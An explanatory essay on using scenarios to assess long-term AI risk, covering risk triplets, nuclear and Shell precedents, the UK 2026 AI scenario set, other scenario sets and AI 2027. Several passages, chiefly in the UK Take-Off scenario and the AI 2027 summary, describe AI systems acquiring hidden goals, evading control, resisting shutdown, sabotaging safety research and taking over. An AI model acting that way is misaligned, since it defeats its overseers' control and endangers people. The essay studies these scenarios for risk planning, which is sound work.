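# Using scenarios to assess long-term AI risk, and how to document the assessment

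## What scenarios are and why AI risk assessment uses them

Scenario-based risk assessment is a way of judging dangers that have no useful accident record. Analysts describe several ways in which events could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and use those estimates to decide what to do. Cold War strategists and oil-company planners developed methods for writing scenarios, and nuclear engineers developed methods for quantifying risk. Researchers now apply both to advanced AI because the harms that worry them most, including human extinction, have never happened.

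This example is adapted from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). A developer releases an AI model with weak safeguards that writes highly convincing phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords). Criminals adapt the model and use it to attack an electricity company. The company's defences fail to detect the new method, the attackers reach the systems that control the grid, and power fails across a whole region.

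People use that story to answer different questions. A security team may only need to know what could happen, in this case that the route exists. An insurer needs to know how likely it is, so it has to put a probability on each step. How bad it would be depends on facts the story leaves out, such as how long the outage lasts and whether the hospitals have working generators. A developer deciding whether to hold the model back needs all of this, plus an estimate of the losses from delay.

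### Scenarios, forecasts, predictions and plans

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, including the starting conditions and causal steps. A forecast gives the likelihood or timing of a defined event, such as a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a region before 2030. A prediction is a claim that the event will happen, with no probability attached. A plan sets out what someone intends to do. For example, an electricity company might plan to stock spare transformers and rehearse a manual restart.

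Forecasters usually try to predict the likely outcome, but a scenario can be worth writing even if it is unlikely, as OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* notes.

Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that corporate planners at General Electric and Shell later shifted the meaning towards alternative end states, regardless of how they came about. Risk analysts need the sequence because safeguards act at particular steps, which a description of the end state leaves out. So Touzet and colleagues want a risk scenario to name the initiating hazard (the source of danger), the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail,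 and the final harm.

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a chosen target. Each category contains two types, and the grid example can be extended to cover all six.

| Category | Type | Question | Applied to the grid example |
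|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likely development continues? | How many attacks on grids will use AI next year? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | What follows if criminals steal the model? |
| Explorative | External | What can happen through factors outside the user's control? | How might attackers use models that the electricity company did not build? |
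| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if the user acts in a certain way? | What could go wrong if the developer releases the model now? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can adjustments to the present system reach the target? | Would better filters and staff training keep the grid safe? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can the user reach the target when the present structure blocks it? | What would it take to move grid control off public networks? |

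This scheme counts a forecast as a kind of scenario. Börjeson and colleagues concede that early scenario writers would have objected, but they keep the broad definition because many practitioners use the word that way. The same breadth causes confusion in AI, where the UK government's set of contrasting futures and AI 2027, a single detailed narrative presented as a best guess, are both called scenarios.

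Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, consider explorative scenarios the best fit for anticipating the effects of AI. They surveyed 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union, and asked each to write a story of about 300 words in which generative AI harms the news environment five years in the future. The stories were supposed to be creative, specific, believable and plausible. This method shows which harms people can imagine, but not which ones to expect.

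### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if an informed person can follow the causal steps leading to it and believe them. In ordinary use, it is probable if it is more likely than not.

Safety engineers have separate terms for possible and plausible accidents. *Risk Assessment* (Haugen and Rausand) defines the worst-case accident as the most harmful one that is physically possible, however unlikely, and the worst credible accident as the most harmful one that a person could reasonably believe in. Early reactor designers considered only credible accidents. They had to plan for a loss of outside power, but a meteor strike, though possible, did not count as credible (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

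A scenario can become more plausible while becoming less probable. If the grid scenario also named the criminal group, the month and the make of the control system, many readers would find it easier to believe, but it would be less likely because each added detail must also turn out to be true. Hudson Institute's text treats plausibility as a virtue but warns against considering only plausible cases, since history contains sequences of events that most observers would have dismissed beforehand. People's sense of what is plausible depends a good deal on what they have already experienced.

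### Risk as a set of triplets

The definition of risk that most of this work relies on comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer goes into a list, and the list is the risk:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

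Here $s_i$ describes scenario number $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $x_i$ measures the damage if it occurs. Risk is the list of everything that can go wrong, with the likelihood and consequence of each item. Without the probabilities, it is a list of hazards. In their illustration, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

They object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both multiply out to one expected death, and hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Their alternative is to sort the scenarios by increasing damage (making sure that no event falls under two of them) and add up the probabilities from the bottom of the list:

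$$P_i = p_i + p_{i+1} + \cdots + p_N$$

$P_i$ is then the probability of damage at least as great as $x_i$, and plotting $P_i$ against $x_i$ gives a curve. A single average discards the shape of that curve, including its high-damage end, which is the part in dispute for catastrophic AI risk.

Nobody can therefore state a risk in this sense without scenarios, because a probability has to be the probability of something and damage has to come from something. Even a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century rests on a single, very coarse scenario. Until the figure's author says what counts as a catastrophe, two readers can agree on 5% while disagreeing about what might happen. Kaplan and Garrick treat every entry on their list as a category containing many variants, so the analyst has to choose how finely to divide the categories. Coarse categories are quick to list, but they are hard to estimate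 and don't show where a safeguard might go.

Critics of early nuclear risk studies raised the harder objection that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so any written list is incomplete, and the scenario nobody thought of may be the one that matters. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add a category, $s_{N+1}$, for everything else. The analyst must give it a probability like any other, based on whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. They add that incompleteness is not an argument against building reactors specifically, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That seems too hasty, because the "everything else" category is presumably much larger for a technology that changes every few months than for one that has been operating for decades.

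### What the numbers can and cannot rest on

Likelihood is how probable someone judges an outcome to be, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. An analyst might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads, after seeing it tossed ten thousand times, and to two governments signing an AI treaty. Confidence is lower in the treaty estimate, which one piece of news could change a lot.

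Kaplan and Garrick similarly distinguish frequency from probability. Frequency is the result of repeated trials, while they define probability as a degree of belief. They calibrate it with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident of that as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. To express how confident the analyst is in the risk curve, they replace the single number $p_i$ with a probability distribution $p_i(\phi_i)$ over $\phi_i$, the frequency with which the scenario would occur if the same course of action were taken many times. The distribution is narrower when the evidence is better.

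This works well for turbines but is more awkward for events that can happen only once, since nobody can sample a thousand histories in which humanity builds superhuman AI. Kaplan and Garrick would allow imagining those histories as a thought experiment. Aven (2010) describes the usual interpretation, in which probabilities for unique situations are subjective.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The next roll of a fair die, by contrast, is uncertain by chance, and no amount of study will help predict it. Whether a given AI model would help a criminal take down a power grid is uncertain mostly because people have not yet found out. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why AI involves so much epistemic uncertainty. Past data are scarce, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers train models on data instead of designing them part by part, so they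 have no blueprint from which to work out how a model will behave. Behaviour in the laboratory also may not carry over to other settings.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One example is a nuclear dispute from around 1970, when regulators wanted to know the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. The manufacturer, General Electric, put it at about one in 400 trillion, while government staff put it at about one in a thousand (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). A gap that large comes from using different models. Multiplying the small failure rates of independent backups gives a tiny probability, but thetiny result disappears if the model allows for a single fault that disables all the backups at once, as the consultant E. P. Epler's did. A manufacturing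 defect of that sort had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

Waiting for accident statistics is reasonable for some AI harms, such as phishing and fraud, which happen every day and can be counted. Unprecedented harms have a count of zero, which is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens at a constant average rate of $\phi$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\phi T}$. With $\phi = 0.3$ and $T = 10$, that chance is about 5%, so ten years without a disaster are strong evidence only against rates above about one every three years. At a rate of one every fifty years, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 82%, so the same record is little evidence against that rate.

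Even this is generous, because the rate is not constant. The models in use change from year to year, and Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn, so a hundred failed phishing attempts shape the next one. A tally that treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will understate the chance that one eventually does.

### The planners, who mostly refused probabilities

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to show the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to nuclear war or away from it, with very different results. According to Millett, Kahn insisted that the stories were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities. Two nuclear-armed powers had never fought a nuclear war that he could study, and a text from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, recommends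 scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. AI analysts use scenarios for much the same reason.

Shell adopted scenarios because it had stopped trusting its forecasts. From 1965 the company ran a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue, while its own longer-range studies suggested that the oil market would soon shift in the producers' favour. Wack, who led the planning group, recounts in *Scenarios* (1985) that Shell tried the new method in 1971 and had adopted it across the company by 1973. He argues that people rely on forecasts because they are usually right, but that forecasts fail when conditions change sharply. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts had the US economy growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

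Wack wanted planners to separate predetermined events from open questions. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, floods downstream are only days away. His first set of four company-wide scenarios covered a wide range of futures, and each was internally consistent, but managers could not act on them. Later versions were based on a closer analysis of what the oil-producing countries would want.

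The 1973 oil crisis made scenario planning famous because Shell had prepared for something like it, though not for its timing. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits the planners only with having envisioned the turmoil "to some extent". One company's success, told largely by its own planners, is weak evidence that the method works in general, but better evidence that scenarios can change what managers are ready for.

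Millett lists three main reasons why planners in this tradition left out probabilities. A probability makes a scenario look like a forecast and lends it false precision. The least likely scenario may be the one that most needs attention. And teams who can agree that a scenario is plausible can rarely agree on how likely it is. Some planners therefore advised managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, but that is itself an assignment of probabilities, and usually one that nobody has argued for. Millett himself thinks that managers drift towards the scenarios they like anyway, and that asking for probabilities brings their assumptions into the open. He had spent decades running projects with a probability-based method, so he was not neutral, but his observation about managers is easy to believe.

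### The engineers, who needed them

Nuclear regulators had to decide whether a particular reactor was safe enough to run, so they needed to know more than whether an accident was plausible. Wellock writes that in 1950 a US safety committee indicated that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would resolve its concerns about the Hanford plutonium reactors. Three years later a General Electric statistician proposed breaking a disaster into a "chain of events", estimating the probability of each event and combining the results. Bartel reports that within eight months the company realized it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and engineers had little understanding of each other's fields.

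A 1957 government study then estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but it based the probability only on a poll of experts. That left the public with a frightening scenario and no credible estimate of its likelihood, and opponents of nuclear power used the scenario effectively.

The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 by a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT, supplied the missing numbers using fault trees and event trees (diagrams that link causes to outcomes). According to a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, an outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised a summary that played down the uncertainty. The Commission disowned the summary. Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after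 a small loss of coolant and operator error. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important contributors to the risk, so its scenarios proved useful even though there was not yet good reason to trust its overall risk figure.

Researchers have since applied both traditions to AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could use. Definitions of AGI vary, and Koessler and Schuett define it as AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The earlier work they cite includes fault and event trees that Barrett and Baum drew in 2017 for a takeover by a superintelligent system. They recommend scenario analysis for finding risks, and doubt that fault and event trees are enough on their own, because an AI catastrophe could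 involve politics and markets as well as failing components.

Touzet and colleagues want to combine scenarios that trace the path from hazard to harm with estimates for the steps along it. They find that most published AI work does one without the other. Developers, for example, mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. A score on a hacking test can go into a risk model, but it doesn't measure deaths or financial losses, and it leaves out who would attack, which target they would choose and what might stop them.

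## How to build a set of contrasting scenarios

The grid attack scenario covers only one route to harm. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios used together, so that assessors can test a plan against futures its author might not have thought of. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains its method clearly enough to follow step by step. The office, which serves the government's chief scientific adviser, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

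### From uncertainties to narratives

More than 70 experts contributed to the 2023 project, which used expert workshops and morphological analysis. Morphological analysis means listing the possible states of several factors, combining them, and removing combinations that contradict themselves.

The team started by choosing critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. How much people will let AI do unsupervised in 2030 qualifies, but whether they will still use it does not, because that is hardly in doubt. The team chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one, it defined an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Picking one end of every axis gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

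To shorten that list, the team checked whether each outcome could coexist with every other. Working with pairs takes much less work because one judgement can rule out many combinations. If the experts decide that very capable AI cannot coexist with very low adoption, they can remove every combination containing both, whatever happens on the other three axes. That is $2^3 = 8$ of the 32 combinations, so one bad judgement would wrongly remove a quarter of the futures under consideration.

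Few pairs are logically contradictory. In the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science notes that highly capable AI could start an arms race and destroy cooperation, or could frighten governments into cooperating. Poor security might deter users, though many may continue anyway. Most removals therefore depend on judgments about what is plausible, so a reviewer should ask for a list of the rejected pairs and the reason for each.

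Thirteen combinations passed the filter in 2023. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each. Because the experts did not vote on likelihood, a scenario's selection is no evidence that it is more probable than the eight they left out.

### What the June 2026 edition contains

The Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the uncertainties. In response to peer reviewers' criticism, it separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how that use affects jobs. It also moved limits on data and computing power into the capability axis. There are now six axes, each scored from 1 to 5.

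| Uncertainty | A score of 1 in 2030 | A score of 5 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and anyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
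| Adoption | Use is regular but uneven, with tight limits on autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life with wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still compete but agree on shared standards |

The ends of each scale mark the range the office considers plausible for 2030. A 1 on capability therefore still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 5 on security still includes some malicious use.

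In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because there isn't enough computing power or good data. People use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and job losses are limited to certain roles. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) nearly match the closed ones. Many firms and countries benefit, but criminals and hostile states also benefit, using the models to automate hacking campaigns that last weeks.

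Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume that AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment holds steady, and allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two US companies supply most users, employers replace staff on a large scale, and only half of those replaced find new work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators have given it control of critical systems in the rush of an arms race.

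| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These scores come from the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution.)

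Four of the five scenarios have a recognisable predecessor from 2023. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It replaced a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes went into Take-Off.

### Five points out of 15,625

Six axes with five possible scores each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, so the five published scenarios are one in every 3,125. Many of the others would fail a coherence test. If the same share passed as in 2023 (13 of 32), about 6,300 would remain, and the five scenarios would be roughly one in 1,270 of those. The share that passes is probably lower, since extra axes create more ways for a combination to contradict itself, but the five scenarios would still be a tiny sample.

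No readable set of scenarios could cover thousands of futures, but a user can easily check the table of scores for gaps that matter to their decision. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1. The set therefore can't help a planner prepare for runaway growth in which AI far outperforms experts and stays under control. The set also has no scenario that combines high capability with low adoption, which the Government Office for Science lists as a real possibility.

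Every pair of scenarios differs on at least five of the six axes. This makes the contrasts strong, but it also makes it hard to tell why a plan fails. If a plan works in Augmented Growth and fails in Take-Off, the cause could be capability, security, lost jobs or the breakdown of cooperation. The planner can find the cause by taking the scenario in which the plan failed and changing one score at a time.

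### Three choices and their price

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios because it regards the future of AI as deeply uncertain and thinks that calculating probabilities cannot resolve that kind of uncertainty. As a result, the scenarios cannot help anyone rank threats. A department with money for one precaution could not use them to choose between preparing for recession-level unemployment and preparing for AI that resists shutdown.

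Verbal statements can also reintroduce judgements of likelihood. In its key findings, the office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier is less likely but not by how much. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it assumed high capability and kept only the three scenarios that share that assumption. This is defensible because a slowdown would probably require less preparation, but a health planner who uses the smaller set may never learn that the original included a slowdown.

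The scenarios also overlap. The office says that the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. The overlap is realistic, and it suits a workshop, where nobody has to decide which scenario the world is in. But it rules out the usual treatment of probabilities, because Kaplan and Garrick's list of triplets requires that no event fall under two scenarios, and here many would.

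Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will fit Transformation Economy at some point before 2035, a 30% chance that it will fit Take-Off at some point, and a 20% chance that it will fit both in turn. (The office mentions a possible route from one to the other, in which AI research becomes fully automated.) Adding 50% and 30% gives 80%, but that counts the shared 20% twice. The chance of at least one is

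$$0.5 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.6.$$

More generally, let $N$ be the number of scenarios in the set that the future turns out to fit. Then

$$P(S_1) + P(S_2) + \cdots + P(S_5) = E[N],$$

where $E[N]$ is the average value of $N$ across all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If every future fits exactly one scenario, $N$ is always 1 and the probabilities must sum to one. With overlapping scenarios $N$ might be 0, 2 or 3, so the sum could be 0.4 or 1.7 without any mistake by the analyst. It could equal one by coincidence, but scaling the figures until it does would change what they mean.

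Even if each scenario stands only for its exact row of scores in 2030, so that no two can both occur, their probabilities will add up to very little, because the five leave out 15,620 other combinations. The three levels of capability are better suited to probabilities. A slowdown, a continuation and a take-off exclude one another in 2030, so someone who defined the boundaries between them exactly could give each a probability, as the section on getting a probability from a scenario explains.

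Finally, the scenarios include no policy response from the UK government. Officials want to test policies against them, and a scenario that already included an effective response would make any proposed policy look better than it is. The scenarios are therefore poor forecasts, because they describe a government that does nothing as mass unemployment develops. Quoting their harms as expected harms assumes that no response would help.

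The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed by allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. A department testing a proposal to join such an agreement would find that in this scenario the UK has apparently already joined.

### A set with branching endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a comparable set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, each defined as something that either happens or does not. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Definitions like this are cruder than a five-point scale, since a 2.9-fold speed-up counts as not achieved, but anyone can check later whether the event occurred. Ratings on a scale are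 harder to check because two officials could disagree over whether global cooperation deserves a 3 or a 4.

The Centre for Future Generations chose factors from the middle of the causal chain and tried to keep them independent of one another. It dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan because that would act mainly through other factors, such as the supply of chips, and dropped job losses because they would largely follow from what AI can do. The UK set does have an axis for labour displacement, which depends heavily on its capability and adoption axes. That suits a government worried about jobs, but it means that the six axes are not all independent.

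Nine yes-or-no factors give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. The researchers ruled out some pairs and triplets of factor values, and published some of their reasons. They thought an arms race without automated AI research was unrealistic, because governments would not see enough at stake. They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse. They say such a future is not unlikely, but they preferred to use their limited number of scenarios for cases where policymakers have something to prevent.

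This is legitimate for a set meant to provoke discussion, but how often open models end in disaster across the set reflects the selection rule and is not evidence about the world. The code printed beside that exclusion, "open-weight models = 1, guardrails = 0", is also wrong. It describes models spreading while protections against misuse fail, which is the case the researchers meant to keep. A second person should check the codes against the written descriptions before anyone runs the filter.

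The researchers grouped what was left into about ten storylines and revised them with 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry. The draft arms-race scenario led to open conflict. Reviewers argued that a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the final version includes both. The team considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each outcome.

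*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, organised by how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a handful of US companies dominate. In Diplomacy, a frightening incident pushes governments to cooperate. In Arms race, the United States and China treat AI as a military asset. In Take-off, automated research leads to superintelligence.

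Each scenario has two endings, which partly solves the diagnosis problem in the UK set. Plateau tells a single story until mid-2027, when a company finishes an enormous training run on which it has staked its strategy. In one ending, the run disappoints, investment collapses, and society adapts to useful, modest AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and hackers remove that model's protections. A planner comparing the two endings can trace their differences to the result of the training run. However, governments pass laws and sign treaties throughout these scenarios, so the scenarios do not provide the policy-free baseline that the UK set aims for.

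### Sets for existential risk

The UK narratives stop in 2030. Take-Off mentions a possible existential threat only in a short outlook to 2040, after the main story. Someone assessing the risk of human extinction would have to write the decisive part of the scenario themselves.

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI, recommends scenario planning because experts and forecasters disagree widely about that risk. Its choice of method depends on how many factors the scenarios vary. With one factor, an analyst can reason through each value separately, as the AI developer Anthropic did when it considered whether making AI safe would be easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. Two factors with three values each give nine combinations. Reasoning through every combination by hand becomes impractical somewhere between four and six factors.

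Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law could be enforced as AI develops. Their factors combine into 486 scenarios, so they mostly examined each factor separately. Convergence Analysis objects that this misses interactions between factors. For example, someone might prefer advanced AI in twenty years to advanced AI in five, and might also prefer safety to be easy, but may want the AI sooner if safety does turn out to be easy.

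Kilian and colleagues went much further, with 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each factor and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. These scenarios summarise what the experts expected, so anything the experts all overlooked will be missing from all four.

For existential risk, Convergence Analysis recommends judging each scenario against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could come about, and "theories of victory", which describe how humanity could avoid one. A theory of victory has to keep working, because even a constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). A scenario that ends well in 2030 but leaves a small, constant risk is therefore not a success. The group also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and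 fail in others, so choosing between them requires deciding which scenarios are more likely. It treats scenario planning as a way to find the right questions to forecast.

### Generating a set by computer

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that builds a set of contrasting scenarios. An analyst first writes a model of the subject by hand, listing the actors and what each wants, the events that can happen, and each event's preconditions and effects. The analyst also names the drivers (the factors whose final values distinguish one future from another), the organisation's concerns, and the outcome it expects. The program then searches every sequence of events up to a fixed length.

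A sequence counts as a scenario if it meets four conditions. It must be plausible, meaning that the events connect and each actor's moves either serve that actor's aims or respond to another actor's move. It must never enter a state that the analyst has declared contradictory. It must change something the organisation cares about, and it must end differently from what the organisation expects. The program keeps one scenario for each combination of driver values it can reach, so two sequences that reach the same combination through different moves count as one.

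In a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, the drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. The program finds two scenarios within three events. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows.

Abdelwahed and colleagues then ran the program as if it were 1 January 2021, for China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight outcomes, which together put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. Three of those five pairs fought within the next five years (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States). The other two did not fight, nor did any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace. Five pairs chosen at random would include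 all three wars about 2% of the time.

That figure makes the result look more impressive than it is. The researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules knowing what had happened, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than an independent test. They counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. In the scenario for Russia's invasion, the war oddly comes about through a Ukrainian appeal to Iran for support. In reality that war overlapped with both of Iran's, but no scenario combined it with either, because five events were too few to start two wars.

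The program produced 12 scenarios for four shipping routes. Three came true and eight did not. The researchers excluded the other, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, because they had used it to set their thresholds. The program also missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when attacks in the Red Sea delayed parts for several European plants, because a stoppage took more than five events to reach in the model. For Panama, it correctly predicted that cargo would be diverted, but it gave the cause as a blockage instead of drought. It also routed the ships around South America, whereas the company had used a railway, which the model did not include.

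Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI risk. The researchers could base the conflict model on an established classification of political events, and they found the shipping model harder to build without one. AI risk has no settled classification either. Their definition of difference is still useful to someone writing scenarios by hand, because it requires the author to say which facts must change before a second story is worth including.

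### Checks for a reviewer

To look for a missing uncertainty, a reviewer can take a recent event that surprised people in the field and check whether any axis covers it. If none does, the set probably needs another axis. The Government Office for Science says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, yet its scenarios have no separate axis for trust. A reviewer can also change only the suspected factor in a scenario and see whether the recommended decision changes. If it does, the factor belongs in the set, even if another has to be removed.

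A comfortable middle scenario sits near the centre of the main axis and turns out well on most of the others. Augmented Growth is an example, with moderate capability, the top scores for security and cooperation, stable employment and an economic boom. Millett observed that managers drift towards scenarios they like, and this one is pleasant and also looks like the moderate forecast. Deleting it would make the set gloomier without making it more honest. It is better to list the conditions the scenario depends on, including the safety agreement and the shortage of computing power that slows automation, and to write a companion scenario in which one of these conditions does not hold.

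The easiest way to spot scenarios that differ only in tone is to list the facts in each that bear on the decision, without the adjectives, and compare them side by side. The result depends on the decision. Transformation Economy and Take-Off describe the job market in almost the same words, so they may effectively be one scenario for an official planning retraining schemes. They are still distinct for an official forecasting tax revenue, because the economy slows in one and grows rapidly in the other.

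Finally, the assessor should check that the set includes the outcome they expect. They should write down their expected scores before reading the scenarios, because reading first will pull their scores towards the nearest narrative. Someone who expects 4, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2 on the six UK axes is a total of six points away from both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and further from the other three scenarios. Testing a plan against this set will not test it against that person's best guess. Abdelwahed and colleagues exclude the expected outcome on purpose, because they want scenarios to challenge the organisation. But a risk assessment needs a separate entry for the expected outcome, since it may be more probable than any of the others.

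## How to write one detailed scenario and check it against events

An assessor who wants an entry for the expected outcome has to write one. The best-known attempt for AI is *AI 2027* (2025), a story of about 50 pages by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. They describe the years from 2025 to 2030, eventually month by month, and call the story their best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published it.

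In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up AI research. By early 2027 the systems have almost automated programming, and China steals the leading model. Each system then helps build a better one, and within about a year this produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, they don't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work.

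### How the authors built the story

The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. While writing, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Co-author Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the first draft dates from early 2024, more than a year before publication. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several later drafts to make them more engaging.

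Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story follows the team's best guess, at each moment, of the most likely continuation. Applied strictly, that rule makes a story too calm. Lifland gives the example of some extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month the likeliest thing is that it doesn't happen, so the story never includes one. But over three years the chance of at least one is

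$$1 - 0.97^{36} \approx 67\%.$$

The team tried to allow for this. Lifland thinks they should probably have gone further, although every wild event in the scenario gives critics something to attack.

The authors had to guess other details. Nobody could say what the AI would want, so they listed hypotheses and used the most likely one, whose probability Lifland remembers as perhaps 10% or 20%. The finished scenario therefore combines main features that the authors thought most likely with details that they expected to get wrong.

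Five supplements cover computing power, timelines, the AI's goals, security, and the speed of takeoff (the step from automated programming to superintelligence). Lifland told AXRP that the computing forecast came early and was used directly in the story, but that the timeline and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explained the reasoning behind it. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of it. The 2027 date was therefore not the output of a model, which matters for the criticisms below.

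The authors finished the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too sure of it. They also tried to write a good ending in which making the AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they could not make the international politics believable. This failure is useful to know about, though it may partly reflect what this group could imagine.

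### Testing a proposal by writing it out

The same technique can test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that the story hasn't overlooked a better move for any actor.

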